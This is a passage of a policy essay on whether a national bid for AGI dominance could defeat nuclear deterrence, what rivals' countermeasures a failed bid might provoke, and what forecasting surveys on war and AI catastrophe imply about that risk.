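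A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Suppose there are 200 such targets and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one target survives is 87 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per target, it is still 18 per cent.

Fearon adds that no leader could know these percentages. Thousands of steps would have to go right in a strike of this kind, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The defender can also make it harder by using decoys. Fearon cites Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer. A cyberattack on the enemy's communications might work for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before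 the enemy regained control of them.

Defence looks even harder, because missiles can change course unpredictably and cheap decoys can multiply the objects a missile shield has to track. Even a perfect shield would not stop a bomb delivered by sea or smuggled in. Fearon points out that drug smugglers regularly get past major efforts to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

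Some of his limits apply however intelligent an AI is. It cannot predict a general's choice of route if the general tosses a coin in private. It cannot forecast a particular war years ahead, because too much depends on details nobody can observe. Even a brilliant weapon design is of no use until people have built the factories, settled their disputes over money and trained the troops.

Economic dominance would not make up for these limits. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous. Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, a war between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. A war between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of destruction. The side that cares more can win, and a country defending its independence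 will usually care more than a rival trying to inspect its laboratories.

Patell and Guest report that Coates, in a forthcoming work, also considers a decisive strategic advantage unlikely, even for a state that alone has powerful AI. On this account, the state would only need to bring the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level, not to zero, but even that depends on several demanding technical conditions. Patell and Guest cite Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) for the same point.

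Fearon's argument has gaps. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons would then be a minor worry. He also expects AI to make mass subversion easier, and a protector might get its way by influencing a rival's politics without threatening its missiles. His countermeasures take time, so if a decisive advantage appeared within weeks, a rival might not have moved its submarines or built its decoys before the bidder acted.

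Even a modest version of the argument changes the risk calculation. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI can defeat retaliation, and a 50 per cent chance that a bid succeeds if it can. The bid then has a 10 per cent chance of success, compared with 40 per cent in the earlier example, and this chance lowers total risk by only 1.5 percentage points. The example's 5 per cent chance of immediate catastrophe adds 4 points, so the bid would raise total risk even if none of its failures were harmful.

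### Countermeasures that could outlast a bid

Fearon concludes that AGI gives no good reason for panic, an arms race or a pre-emptive attack. This is reassuring about the prospect of one country dominating all the others, but less so about failed bids, because of what rivals would do to make a bid fail.

His own list of countermeasures includes missiles that need no further contact with their commanders after launch, nuclear weapons in remote orbits or on the seabed, and small bombs hidden in an enemy's cities. He calls the missiles dangerous and warns that efforts to restore the ability to retaliate could increase risks. A government that had hidden a bomb in a foreign port would find it hard to admit this after the bid stalled, and the bomb could be stolen or go off by accident. He also mentions keeping submarines in lakes that hostile navies cannot reach. This would do much less harm.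 The damage from a failed bid could therefore depend on which countermeasures governments could arrange most quickly.

Even if Fearon is right, rivals may disagree with him and take these measures. Karl Mueller stresses in his paper in the collection that leaders act on their expectations. Frelinger and Mueller attribute the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

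Publicising Fearon's argument might therefore prevent some of the damage, because a government that trusts its deterrent has less reason to hide bombs abroad. But generals are unlikely to rely on a political scientist's reasoning if they can ask for more missiles instead, and the bidder's supporters would be telling everyone that the old rules no longer applied.

### Would faster development be safer?

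Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, argues that the danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have or intend and assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster route to AGI would shorten this period. Once AGI existed, it might also help governments predict how an adversary would respond to sanctions or a blockade, and so make fewer mistakes in a crisis.

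Brundage thinks speed creates danger because competitors cut corners on safety to save time. He notes that the written policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the company to relax its safeguards if other companies did. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to test a model before its release.

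The two views rest on very different timetables. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. AI has since advanced at a pace much closer to Brundage's timetable. If the ambiguous period will be short anyway, shortening it further achieves less.

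Moving faster reduces the total danger only if it doesn't raise the danger of each year too much. If it cuts the ambiguous period from ten years to five, each of those years must be less than twice as dangerous as before. Kreps's argument also holds only if governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power. She acknowledges that a state hoping for an edge may prefer secrecy, and a state bidding for dominance would have more reason for secrecy than most.

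A stalled bid would be particularly bad on her account, because the technology that was supposed to end the ambiguity would not have arrived. Her argument favours finishing quickly, so it gives no reason to worry less about a project that starts quickly and does not finish.

### Forecasts of war and AI catastrophe

In late 2024 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed 357 strategists and forecasters about the following ten years, including some events that a failed bid might make more likely. About 40 per cent expected a world war by 2035, and 65 per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force.

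These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If 40 per cent of the group thought a world war was 60 per cent likely and the rest thought it was 10 per cent likely, the average estimate would be 30 per cent. An attack on Taiwan is the most obvious way for a war between China and the United States to start, but it would not necessarily lead to one.

In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 forecasters with strong track records for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median forecaster 1 per cent. The question covered every possible nuclear war, including one between Russia and NATO.

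The institute's largest study of extreme risks was a 2022 tournament. Its participants were 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, and 80 experts on particular risks. They estimated the chance of several disasters by 2100. The study defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
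|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but their views barely converged. Superforecasters have the better record in general, but that record concerns questions that resolve within a few years. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. They gave AI less than a 10 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It reached that standard in July 2025.

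AI researchers' estimates tend to be closer to the experts'. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over our future. Depending on how the question was worded, between about 38 and 51 per cent put the chance at 10 per cent or more. All these figures are at least two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

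### What the forecasts imply about harmful failure

None of these forecasts covers harmful failure itself, but they can set upper limits on its risk, since the extra risk from failed bids is part of the total risk.

Suppose a harmful failure adds 10 percentage points to existential risk, as in the earlier worked example. If the total risk this century is 1 per cent, the superforecasters' figure for extinction, then the chance of such a failure is at most 10 per cent. With the experts' figure of 6 per cent, the limit is 60 per cent. If a harmful failure adds only 1.7 points, the amount Ord attributed to great-power rivalry, the superforecasters' figure gives a limit of 59 per cent and the experts' figure gives no limit.

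| Risk added by a harmful failure | Limit if total risk is 1% | Limit if total risk is 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% | 60% |
| 1.7 points | 59% | none |

Even these limits are too strict, because the question about extinction left out other existential catastrophes, such as permanent tyranny. They also apply to the chance that a harmful failure happens at all. The chance that a bid fails harmfully, if one is made, could be higher, since there may never be a bid. If a bid happens in only half of all futures, the lowest limit in the table rises from 10 to 20 per cent.

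The limits are still useful for checking whether beliefs are consistent. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk cannot consistently believe both that harmful failures are likely this century and that each adds ten percentage points to that risk.

The nuclear forecast similarly limits the probability of immediate catastrophe. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people by 2045, the chance that a bid happens and ends in such a war by then is at most 5 per cent. But if a bid had only a 10 per cent chance of happening by then, the chance that it would end in such a war could be as high as 50 per cent without contradicting the forecast.

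If Fearon and Coates are right that a bid is unlikely to succeed, and the low estimate of war still holds once a bid has begun, most bids that avoid a loss of control would end in either harmless or harmful failure. The proportion of each depends on what rivals do in the meantime, which neither group of specialists estimates.

Forecasters could better estimate the harm from a failed bid with pairs of conditional questions. They might estimate China's military spending in 2035 if the United States starts a crash programme for superintelligence and abandons it, and again if it never starts one. They could also estimate, in each case, how likely it is that the channel for AI emergencies the two governments agreed on in 2026 will still be working. A crash programme is more likely when relations are already bad, so the difference between the two answers would partly reflect those bad relations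 as well as any harm from the programme. To separate the two, forecasters would have to compare scenarios that start with the same level of hostility.
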